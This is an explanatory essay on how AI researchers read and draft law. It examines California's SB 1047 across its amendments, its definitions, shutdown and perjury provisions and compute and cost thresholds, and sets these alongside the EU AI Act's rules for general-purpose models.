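# How technical AI researchers read, draft and argue about law

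## What legal fluency means and how AI rules are made

Legal fluency is the ability to read, discuss and help write legal texts accurately without being a lawyer. People who build and study artificial intelligence have needed it since about 2023, when governments began writing rules for the most capable AI models and went to machine learning researchers for advice. Researchers, few of whom had studied law, have since helped draft bills, signed open letters for and against them, chaired the writing of a European code of practice and petitioned government agencies.

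Much of this work concerned two measures. SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risk from the largest AI models. The version the legislature passed required a company that spent $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to modify one, to test whether the model could enable critical harm, meaning disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from specified causes (CalMatters 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. California enacted a narrower law on the same subject, SB 53, a year later.

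The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models, which in the Act's terms pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

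### Talking law without practising it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to speak a specialist's language without practising the specialty. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) base the idea on the claim that a community needs both practice and talk to maintain its understanding of the world, but one person can acquire that understanding from talk alone. Managers of technical projects, peer reviewers, and sports coaches who never played all depend on interactional expertise.

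Collins learned how demanding the skill is from gravitational-wave physicists, with whom he began fieldwork in the mid-1990s. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with instruments 4 kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the project needed, and that the extra length would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins was not a physicist, but he asked what a physicist would have asked next, which was whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", a set-up that the big instruments would need. It had not. When Collins asked whether some noise could depend on the set-up, Barish readily agreed, but he classed it as technical noise, which would be tedious to remove but did not threaten the design.

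A researcher reading a bill needs the same skill. If the bill requires safety tests, a fluent reader asks what happens to a developer that tests honestly but gets the answer wrong. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 covered this case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the developer still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

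Collins and Evans also use a formal test, the imitation game. A judge questions an expert and a pretender, sees only their answers and tries to tell which is which. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade in the field, but the rules made this easier. They excluded mathematics and personal questions, and editors removed obvious marks of style from the answers. Collins and Evans therefore don't make passing a condition of having the expertise. They ask people who claim it to imagine the game and work out which questions would defeat them.

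In a legal version of the test, one lawyer would write questions about a bill, a second lawyer and an AI researcher would answer them, and a third lawyer would mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Everyday conduct is weaker evidence of fluency, but much easier to observe. Fluent readers cite a dated version of the text, check the definitions before they argue about the duties, and can name who enforces a duty and what penalty applies. They can state the other side's reading in words that side accepts, and they know when to stop and ask a lawyer.

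Feeling that one understands a subject is poor evidence that one does. Collins and Evans warn that a clear explanation of a science gives readers a false sense of understanding, and a good summary of a bill can surely do the same. They also suspect that fluency in a field fades without regular contact with its practitioners, although they say this still needs testing.

Physicists can't detect a gravitational wave by talking, but legislatures make law out of words, so a researcher who proposes wording for a bill is already practicing lawmaking, not just talking about it. Holding one's own in conversation with lawyers is therefore only weak evidence of success. Better evidence is whether the clause still works after lawyers who want to defeat it have read it.

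### The kinds of legal text

A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it could appear in several kinds of text, and a developer that skips the test faces quite different consequences depending on which text contains the duty.

| Kind of text | Who makes it | How it would express the duty | What happens if a developer does not test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (in the EU, a regulation) | A legislature | A general command to test certain models before release | A public authority sues or imposes a fine |
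| Agency rule | An agency using powers from a statute, usually after public comment | The particulars: which tests, when, what to file | The agency or a court applies the statute's penalties; the developer may argue that the agency exceeded its powers |
| Guideline | An agency, or the European Commission | An account of what the agency thinks "test" means | Nothing directly, but the agency will probably follow its own reading when it enforces the statute |
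| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts, with companies and civil society taking part | Specific testing measures that a signatory commits to | The developer must show some other way that it complies with the law |
| Technical standard | A standards body such as ISO, largely through experts from industry | A repeatable procedure for running and recording the test | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
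| Tort law | Judges, case by case | No advance wording; a court asks whether a careful developer would have tested | An injured person sues for damages after the harm |

In practice these texts depend on one another, as in the March 2024 version of SB 1047. The bill itself set the core duties. It required a developer to decide, before training, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a "hazardous capability", such as enabling someone to make a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could not, the developer had to put safeguards in place before training and test the model afterwards. The state's Attorney General could sue violators for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

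But the bill also required developers to follow all "covered guidance". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that phrase included guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal measurement agency) and from a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. It also included standards from standards bodies, and even best practices commonly recognised by "relevant experts in academia or the nonprofit sector". This one definition would have made non-binding guidelines and standards part of a statutory duty. It might have done the same for a consensus among AI safety researchers about how to run a test. Someone who read only the sentence about testing would have missed most of what the bill required.

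Tort law can apply to AI without an AI statute. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care or skill, and judges have worked out over many cases what that requires. An injured person could use this rule today to sue a developer for negligence in releasing an untested model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. SB 1047 left existing duties like this in place, and its March 2024 version also told the Frontier Model Division to propose model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability.

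The EU arranges its texts in a more deliberate sequence. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave). A code of practice, published by the Commission in July 2025, describes how providers might do this, and they may rely on it to demonstrate compliance. A European technical standard may later take over that role. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard and brings a presumption of conformity, which means that whoever meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duty it covers.

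### The path of a California bill

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps write and promote it. SB 1047's author was Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, and its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. A bill first goes to policy committees, which examine its substance and often press the author for amendments. An appropriations committee then considers the cost and can hold an expensive bill in a "suspense file", where many bills die. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) shows SB 1047 entering the Senate's suspense file on 6 May and leaving it, with amendments, on 16 May. The full Senate passed the bill on 21 May. The vote was 32–1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill then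 went through the same process in the Assembly, which passed an amended version on 28 August. The Senate had to vote again to accept the changes, and did so the next day. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of both houses can override a veto, though this almost never happens. Governor Newsom had until 30 September to decide, according to Economic Security California Action's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). He vetoed the bill on 29 September.

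Published counts of the Assembly vote on SB 1047 differ. LAist, in *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, gave 41–9, while CalMatters gave 48–15. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), gives a final result of 48–16. Nearly a hundred pages after the vote, it lists fourteen members who recorded their votes later that day, seven for and seven against. Without those votes the count is 41–9, so LAist's figure matches the roll call before the additions. Forty-one is also the bare majority that a bill needs in the 80-seat Assembly. CalMatters's figure matches neither count.

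### The path of an EU regulation

In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, must agree on the same text. They usually settle their differences in closed talks with the Commission. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The deal included rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal lacked. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions.

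The Act leaves many details to later texts. A *delegated act* lets the Commission change certain non-essential parts of the law, unless Parliament or the Council objects. For example, the Commission could move the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, currently 10^25 FLOP used in training. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and laws use the total number used in training as a measure of a model's size.) An *implementing act* lets the Commission set uniform details for applying the law, with oversight from a committee of member states. The Commission can use one to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Guidelines, which carry less legal weight, explain to companies how the Commission interprets the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

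### Misreadings, ambiguous texts and forecasts

People who disagree about a bill often accuse each other of not having read it, sometimes rightly. A claim about what a legal text requires is a misreading if it contradicts the text in force at the time or settled law. A bill is not yet in force, so a claim about it should be compared with the version current when the claim was made. Someone who said in April 2024 that SB 1047 banned all training runs above 10^26 FLOP would have misread it. That month's version prohibited a developer from starting training only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

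Other disputes come from the wording. The same version listed several hazardous capabilities and then added "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security". Careful readers could disagree about whether that phrase covers an AI system that wrecked confidence in an election, without either side misreading the text. Settling the question would take a better definition or, eventually, a court ruling.

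Drafting mistakes are part of a bill's text too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the words "in 2024" had been left by mistake in the definition of a covered model (one large or costly enough to fall under the bill), and that Wiener, the bill's author, had agreed to remove them. A critic who relied on those words in March was still reading the bill correctly as printed.

A forecast concerns what people will do with the text, such as whether an Attorney General will sue, which precautions a jury will find reasonable, or whether companies will leave the state. It can be well or badly argued, but quoting the bill cannot settle it. Forecasts are easy to mistake for statements about the text, and a bill's supporters make them as readily as its opponents. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott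 Wiener's office announced that SB 1047 "creates no new obligations for startups". This is wrong as a claim about the text, because the duties depended on the model and not on the company's age or size, but it was defensible as a forecast that no start-up would train a model above the threshold, which the office expected to cost over $100 million. Elsewhere in the announcement, the office accurately stated that the duties did not apply to start-ups "developing less potent models".

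## Reading a bill accurately

A reader can test most claims about a bill by first finding the version that was current on the day of the claim and reading its definitions before its duties. The next steps are to work out who owes the duty, what standard they have to meet, and who can enforce it with what penalty.

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times, so finding the right version takes some care. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists five Senate amendments between 20 March and 16 May, and five Assembly amendments, on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. A reader should therefore compare an op-ed of 6 August with the 3 July text, not with the bill that reached the governor. Amended texts often print the old words, struck through, alongside the new ones, and the strikethrough can disappear when someone copies the text. In *Guide to SB 1047*,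 the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned readers about this but still quoted a definition containing the words "any all of the following", where "all" had replaced "any".

A bill's definitions can make a duty much narrower than it first looks. SB 1047 defined artificial intelligence broadly enough to include much ordinary software. Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, argued that courts could easily apply the bill to "even pedestrian software". Senator Scott Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, answered that the next definition, that of a covered model, ruled this out. He was right, because the developer's duties concerned covered models, and ordinary software falls far below the thresholds in that definition. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law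 firm's summary, also described the bill as applying only to developers of covered models.

The remaining steps are easiest to see on a single duty. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to put appropriate safeguards against critical harm in place before releasing a covered model. The developer was whoever first trained the model, or whoever fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) above a set threshold. The standard was reasonable care, as in ordinary negligence law. The Attorney General could sue, and could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, but only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Readers also have to look outside the bill for the meaning of some words, such as "perjury", which has a meaning in California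 criminal law that SB 1047 did not restate.

### Start-ups and academics

In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs". If she meant that budding coders had duties under the bill, she misread it, because the bill did not count someone as a "developer" for building an app on another company's model or fine-tuning that model cheaply.

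Li acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but argued that they would cross it if governments funded academic AI as generously as she wants. That forecast is compatible with the bill, which had no exemption for universities. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts Li's remark about coders among the misrepresentations. But it also loosely describes the bill as "exempting" academics, who were outside it only because they could not afford to train a covered model.

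Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, made a more careful version of the same criticism. He told Fortune (2024) that public or philanthropic organisations might also train the models the bill covered. The bill's text supports him on philanthropies. A developer had to be a "person", and the definition of that word listed companies, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "nongovernmental" suggests that the definition excluded government bodies. A private university could therefore have been a developer, but it was arguable whether a public one could.

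The fullest reply from the bill's opponents was a letter to Wiener from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), signed by its chief legal officer. Wiener had written that SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. The firm answered that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The firm was right about cost, because under the text then in print, a fine-tuned model became a covered model once the fine-tuning used enough computing power, whatever it cost. Legislators added a $10 million minimum only in August. Brookings attributes the firm's objection to a misunderstanding of the word "developer". Wiener's letter mentions the fine-tuning route in one place and leaves it out in others.

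Two of the firm's other claims do not survive a reading of the definitions:

- The letter says that anyone who modifies a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". The bill did have a category of "covered model derivatives" with no minimum amount of modification, but the duties concerning derivatives fell on the developer, and a person who made a small modification was not one.
- The letter says that three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. That threshold measured the computing power someone spent on fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the higher threshold for new models applied.

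The firm made a stronger argument when it noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models. Like his office's February announcement, Wiener's statement that start-ups "aren't covered by the bill" presents a forecast as if it were a rule in the text.

Critics also had a better case in the spring than in August. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, a May 2024 article for the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz explained that the bill then also covered models trained with less computing power than the threshold, if they performed as well as a model trained above it could have in 2024. The bill had no cost test yet, so as training methods improved, a small company might have built a covered model for far less than $100 million. By 5 June the definition required a model both to exceed the compute threshold and to cost more than $100 million to train.

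Both sides overstated what the bill said about companies outside California. Y Combinator wrote that the bill "as written" would not burden non-Californian companies, and Wiener replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, but the text contained neither rule. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the bill did not require any connection with California, and pointed to the legal presumption that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders. The bill's reach was therefore ambiguous, and a court would have had to decide how much business in California was enough for it to apply.

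### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run a copy. A developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. If SB 1047 required developers to be able to switch off those copies, no one could lawfully have released a covered model with open weights.

The answer depends on the definition of "full shutdown", which changed three times.

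| Version | What the developer had to be able to shut down |
|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | The model and all its copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person" |
| 5 June | Copies on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed models |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" |
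| Final text, August | Training, "a covered model controlled by a developer", and derivatives controlled by a developer |

In the spring, some critics read the definition as covering every copy in existence. Mowshowitz calls this a misreading, arguing that drafters who meant every copy would have had no reason to mention custody, control or possession. This is a good argument, and lawyers use the same one when they presume that every word in a statute has an effect. But the phrase was "of a person", which includes a stranger who downloads a model. The 5 June amendment replaced those words with references to the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. Brookings says that versions before 20 June "unambiguously" required the developer to control the model. This is true of the 5 June text but overstates how clear the spring text was.

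MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that the exception added on 5 June was meant to reassure open-source developers. The exception excluded models whose users had received access under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". An open-source licence fits that description, since anyone may accept it, but few developers would recognise their licence in those words. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusions were unnecessarily hard to interpret, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed to simplify the definition.

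The simplified version, printed on 20 June, was the one that could reasonably be read either way. "Controlled by a developer" qualified derivatives but not "a covered model". Andreessen Horowitz naturally concluded that the duty applied to all covered models, "whether in the control of the developer or not". When drafters put a condition on one item in a list and leave it off the next, readers usually assume the omission is deliberate. Supporters could point to another definition, under which a derivative included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". On that reading, a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control, so the duty did not apply to it. The firm's letter did not address this definition.

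Li's op-ed appeared when this was the current version of the bill. She wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model over the threshold and that developers would fear losing the programs they had downloaded. Brookings concludes that it is ambiguous whether she misrepresented the bill, and the bill's wording supports that conclusion. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which had no part in the dispute, also summarised the duty as covering "a covered model" without mentioning control.

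The Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that the shutdown duty extended only to models developers "themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. This was evidence of what the drafters intended, but the analysis was not part of the bill. Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that recent amendments had made the point "crystal clear", but they had not. The final amendments added the missing words, "controlled by a developer". After that, anyone who claimed that the duty covered other people's copies was misreading the bill.

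Other predictions about open-weight models did not depend on the definition. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told Wiener that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models, and that liability for misuse would lead companies to stop releasing open models. These are forecasts about how businesses would behave. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had gone further in the spring, when, as Mowshowitz quotes him, he said that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". As worded, that claim misreads the bill, because most open models were too small for it to cover. If the claim is limited to the largest open models, it is a forecast that no developer could release them and still meet the bill's safety duties.

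There was a serious case for that narrower forecast. Brookings points out that people could strip the safeguards from the open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might have found it careless to release a dangerous model with safeguards that weak, even though the developer had no duty to shut down anyone else's copy. Brookings adds that existing negligence law might lead to the same result without the bill.

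### The Frontier Model Division

Brian Chau, executive director of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, wrote in the spring that SB 1047 would concentrate power, "even military power", in the Frontier Model Division. His group said in a call to action that the Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Mowshowitz, who quotes both texts, calls these claims false.

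The bill set out the Division's functions in a list, so they are easy to check. In the text that the Assembly committee printed in June, the Division was to:

- review developers' certifications and advise the Attorney General on possible violations
- issue guidance, accredit auditors and publish anonymised reports of safety incidents
- charge fees and propose model jury instructions
- appoint advisers on open-source AI, and others to advise the governor on when AI might justify a state of emergency

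Nothing in the list let the Division search premises, arrest anyone, stop a release or impose a fine. The emergency provisions came closest to Chau's language, but they left the decision with the governor. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. The claims about police and military powers are therefore the clearest misreadings in the disputes over SB 1047.

Chau also called the Division "a new regulatory entity", and he had a point. The Division's guidance was part of the "covered guidance" that the spring text made binding. Mowshowitz denies that the bill created a new regulatory agency, on the grounds that the Division could not enforce anything, but an office that writes guidance companies must follow is a regulator in the ordinary sense, even if someone else takes those companies to court.

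In June the Division lost some of this power, because developers now only had to "consider" its guidance. But it gained the power to change the computing-power thresholds from 2027 and to decide which auditors developers could use. The Assembly committee said this would let the Division "determine which entities are subject to the provisions of this bill", and put a five-member board over it for that reason.

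Andreessen Horowitz wrongly objected that the bill set "no requirements or guardrails" on changes to the thresholds. The committee's text required the Division to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk. The Division also could not change the $100 million cost test. The firm's concern about guidance was better founded. It said courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, so a developer that ignored voluntary guidance might still be held liable in a lawsuit. In August legislators removed the Division. The final bill gave the power to update the thresholds to an existing state agency, with an expanded board to approve its regulations.

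### Perjury and honest mistakes

Until August, the bill required a senior officer of each covered developer to certify the company's compliance every year, under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator wrote that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

This misreads settled law, not the wording of the bill. According to Brookings, a perjury conviction in California requires that the defendant willfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. An officer who certifies a model's risks in good faith and turns out to be wrong has not committed perjury. Wiener made the same point in his reply.

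*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, took the argument further. It quoted "under penalty of perjury" against Wiener and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison. The bill did therefore threaten prison for lying, but the association also said that developers could face perjury charges if they failed to imagine every harmful use of their models, which repeats Y Combinator's error.

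The same page reproduces an example from Ball. An attacker who writes his own malicious code asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords at a wastewater plant. Ball wrote that the AI company "might be investigated for perjury". That is a weak forecast, because the company in his example has not told the government anything it knew to be untrue.

Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers made the best version of the case. They conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct, and said the test was willfulness, which includes knowing the relevant facts. They objected to what the officer had to swear to. The certification had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms a model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent them, both of which are matters of judgment. The firm expected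 nervous officers to list every risk their lawyers could think of, which would make the certifications less informative. It cited research in which too much financial disclosure led analysts to make worse decisions. The forecast is well argued and doesn't depend on misreading the law. Their letter overreaches only where it suggests that an officer could face prosecution for leaving out a dire outcome "regardless of likelihood".

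Supporters also relied on a forecast when they said that prosecutors almost never charge perjury. That may well be true, but the frequency of charges does not define the offence. Brookings reports that some people worried an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a company, and the rarity of past charges does not rule that out. The final bill dropped the penalty of perjury but still required officers to sign a statement of compliance. Brookings says that ordinary civil liability for false statements to the government replaced the penalty.

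### Harm from publicly available information

Supporters often reassured critics that a developer would not be responsible if its model only repeated what anyone could find online. The list of changes in thezvi's August guide to the bill included "Harms that could have been caused by publicly available information are exempt." The final text was narrower. It excluded harm from information only if the information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models or their derivatives.

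The exclusion had two earlier forms. At first the bill counted a harm only if it would have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought that this excluded too many harms. For example, the bill might not have covered a robot that stabbed people, because its maker could have stabbed them just as easily. The committee's June version excluded harm from any information that was "otherwise publicly accessible", and the supporters' summary describes that wording fairly. The committee called this solution imperfect, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI system. The final text dealt with that problem and added "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person".

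With those additions, information no longer qualified for the exclusion just because it was public. A technical result in a specialist archive is public, but an ordinary person might have no realistic way to get it. If a covered model supplied that result to someone who used it to cause a critical harm, the exclusion might not apply. The exclusion also covered only information that a model outputs, so it did not protect a developer whose model carried out a cyberattack itself, even if textbooks described the method. The claim that harm from public information never counted is therefore a misreading of the final bill, though the guide prints the full clause further down.

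Supporters and critics argued online about how much the qualifier changed. One critic said that the "ordinary person" of negligence law knows very little, so a developer could be liable for passing on facts that any specialist would consider basic. A supporter replied that the test was what an ordinary person could access, not what that person already knew. Ordinary people can use search engines and smaller AI models, and the bill counted both as other sources, so on this view the exclusion was very wide.

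The supporter's reading is closer to the words, but it leaves a hard case. Suppose a paper is free to download but written in jargon only a biologist would understand, and a covered model explains it to a layman. The exclusion applies if "accessible" means obtainable, but it may not if the word means obtainable in a form an ordinary person could use, and the explanation may also count as new information. The bill is ambiguous here, because careful readers could disagree. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Attorney General would have had to show that the model caused or "materially enabled" the harm and that the developer had broken one of its duties.

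The critic then asked why the law should treat a chatbot's explanation more harshly than a popular lecturer's video on the same subject. That is a fair question about whether the bill was wise, but it is irrelevant to what the bill covered. The argument went better once the two sides separated these questions.

### Corrections and amendments

The best-known corrections of these claims came from people who wanted the bill to pass. Wiener wrote it. Sunny Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, answered a group of House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors. Mowshowitz supported the bill, but in May he also described two real drafting flaws, one of which would have let a company train an existing model much further without taking on any duties. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Li in an open letter that her op-ed did not fit his understanding of the bill, and complained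 that she had offered too little as an alternative. Brookings took no formal side, but all four misrepresentations it examined came from opponents, and it did not examine supporters' summaries in the same way.

The critics had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. According to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*, the firm was also one of three lead investors in a $230 million funding round for Li's start-up, World Labs. These interests give readers a reason to check both sides' quotations from the bill against its text, though they don't settle what a definition means.

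Several of the August amendments dealt with disputed passages. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, and removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. Brookings believes that misconceptions about the bill produced some of the opposition that these changes were meant to satisfy. An amendment is therefore poor evidence that critics had read the earlier text correctly. The shutdown and fine-tuning changes fixed wording that had, or could be read to have, the meaning Andreessen Horowitz gave it. But legislators also removed the perjury provision, even though the bill had never made honest mistakes a crime.

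## Defining which AI models a law covers

Much of the argument about SB 1047 was over how to define a "covered model". Technical researchers can probably help more with this definition than with any other drafting task, because it consists largely of quantities they already work with. A lawyer can write "10^26 operations" correctly without knowing what such a training run costs or how soon that cost will halve.

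### Why laws count computing power

A law that applied to "dangerous models" would be hard to obey. SB 1047's first duties began before training, when there was no model to test, so a developer had to be able to tell from its plans alone whether the bill applied. Lawyers call a rule a bright line when a measurable fact settles whether it applies. A speed limit is a bright line, while a ban on reckless driving is a standard that a court has to apply case by case. Speed limits sometimes penalise a careful driver on an empty road, but legislators accept that because drivers know the limit in advance.

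A bright-line definition also has to keep working as AI changes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, as advising that a definition of AI should be broad enough to fit the technology as it develops and narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects. These aims conflict because the precise numbers that make a law's reach clear go out of date soonest.

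Developers can estimate training compute before they start. For the kind of neural network behind chatbots, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more for the correction that follows. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

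Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. They also use it as a stand-in for a developer's budget, since a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without naming them.

Training compute is a rough measure of danger. A small model trained on virus genomes might be more useful than a large chatbot to someone making a biological weapon. Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and the measure also leaves out the computing a model does later to work through a user's problem at length. A compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to examine more closely, but it can't show that a particular model is dangerous.

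Small wording choices also affect which models a law covers. SB 1047 counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the definition by switching to integer arithmetic. But the bill didn't specify which computing counted as training. The EU AI Act's introductory recitals include compute used to generate synthetic training data, and SB 53, California's later law, expressly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

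### SB 1047's definition through its versions

| Version | Model trained from scratch | Model made by fine-tuning a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | A derivative, however long the fine-tuning |
| Late June | More than 10^26 operations, costing more than $100 million | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, at any cost |
| August | As in June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

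The March version's second route, similar performance on commonly used benchmarks, was meant to keep the law current. If a new method produced an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the law would still cover it. But this route removed the bright line, because a developer would have had to predict before training how well its model would score, and on which tests.

Wiener had agreed to remove the words "in 2024" from the part of the same definition that set the compute threshold, but they were still there. Read literally, they limited that part to models trained with more than 10^26 operations during 2024. An ordinary California bill passed in 2024 takes effect the following January, so the threshold would have applied only to models trained before developers had any duties under the bill.

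By May the year had a purpose, as the fixed point of comparison in the performance test. But a law that uses a fixed comparison covers more models as training methods improve. This was the critics' better argument that spring, and in June the definition relied on compute and cost alone.

### How falling prices shrink the definition

The cost test also drifted, but in the opposite direction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it as the cost of the computing at "the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed it. A company that owned its chips therefore had to price them as if it had rented them. Because the test used the price at the start of training, a later fall in prices could not exempt a model whose training had already begun, but it could exempt the next training run of the same size.

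The bill defined a computing cluster as a group of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. Suppose each GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, could in theory perform 10^15 operations per second but achieves 40 percent of that in practice. It then does 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million GPU-hours. On a cluster of 100,000 such chips, which just meets the bill's definition, the run takes 29 days.

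The run costs about $139 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which makes the model covered, but only $69 million at $1, which leaves it outside the bill. Below $1.44 per GPU-hour, the compute threshold has no effect, and the cost test alone determines the smallest run that produces a covered model.

| Price per GPU-hour | Cost of a 10^26 run | Covered? | A covered run must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | Yes | 10^26 |
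| $2.00 | $139 million | Yes | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | No | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | No | 2.88 × 10^26 |

The prices are illustrative, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Better engineering has the same effect as cheaper chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, a 10^26 run would cost just under $100 million if the developer got 56 percent of the theoretical speed out of its chips instead of 40 percent. The final bill also raised its dollar amounts each year in line with consumer prices, so the threshold would have risen while computing got cheaper.

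Developers could also disagree in good faith about the "average market price." Cloud companies charge much less per hour for a chip reserved long-term than for one rented on the spot, and the price depends on the type of chip. One developer might reasonably arrive at $2 and another at $1.40, in which case the law would cover only the first. A researcher reviewing this clause could have asked the drafters to name a published price index, or at least a type of contract.

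Whether the drift was a defect depends on the law's purpose. The Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". If the danger lies at the frontier, where nobody knows what a new model can do, a law should stop covering models of a given size once they become cheap to train and familiar. The $100 million test does this without amendment, and small companies can be sure that the law will not cover them.

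But the bill defined critical harm in absolute terms. If a model that costs $139 million to build can help someone cause that harm, it can still do so when the cost falls to $69 million, and by then more companies can afford to build it, some of them with weaker security. On this view, the cost test would remove the duties just as the capability spread. For the harms the bill listed, this is the stronger argument, unless defences improve as fast as prices fall. The drafters could have exempted small companies directly, for example by revenue, which would have protected start-ups without dropping models from the bill's coverage as they became cheaper to build.

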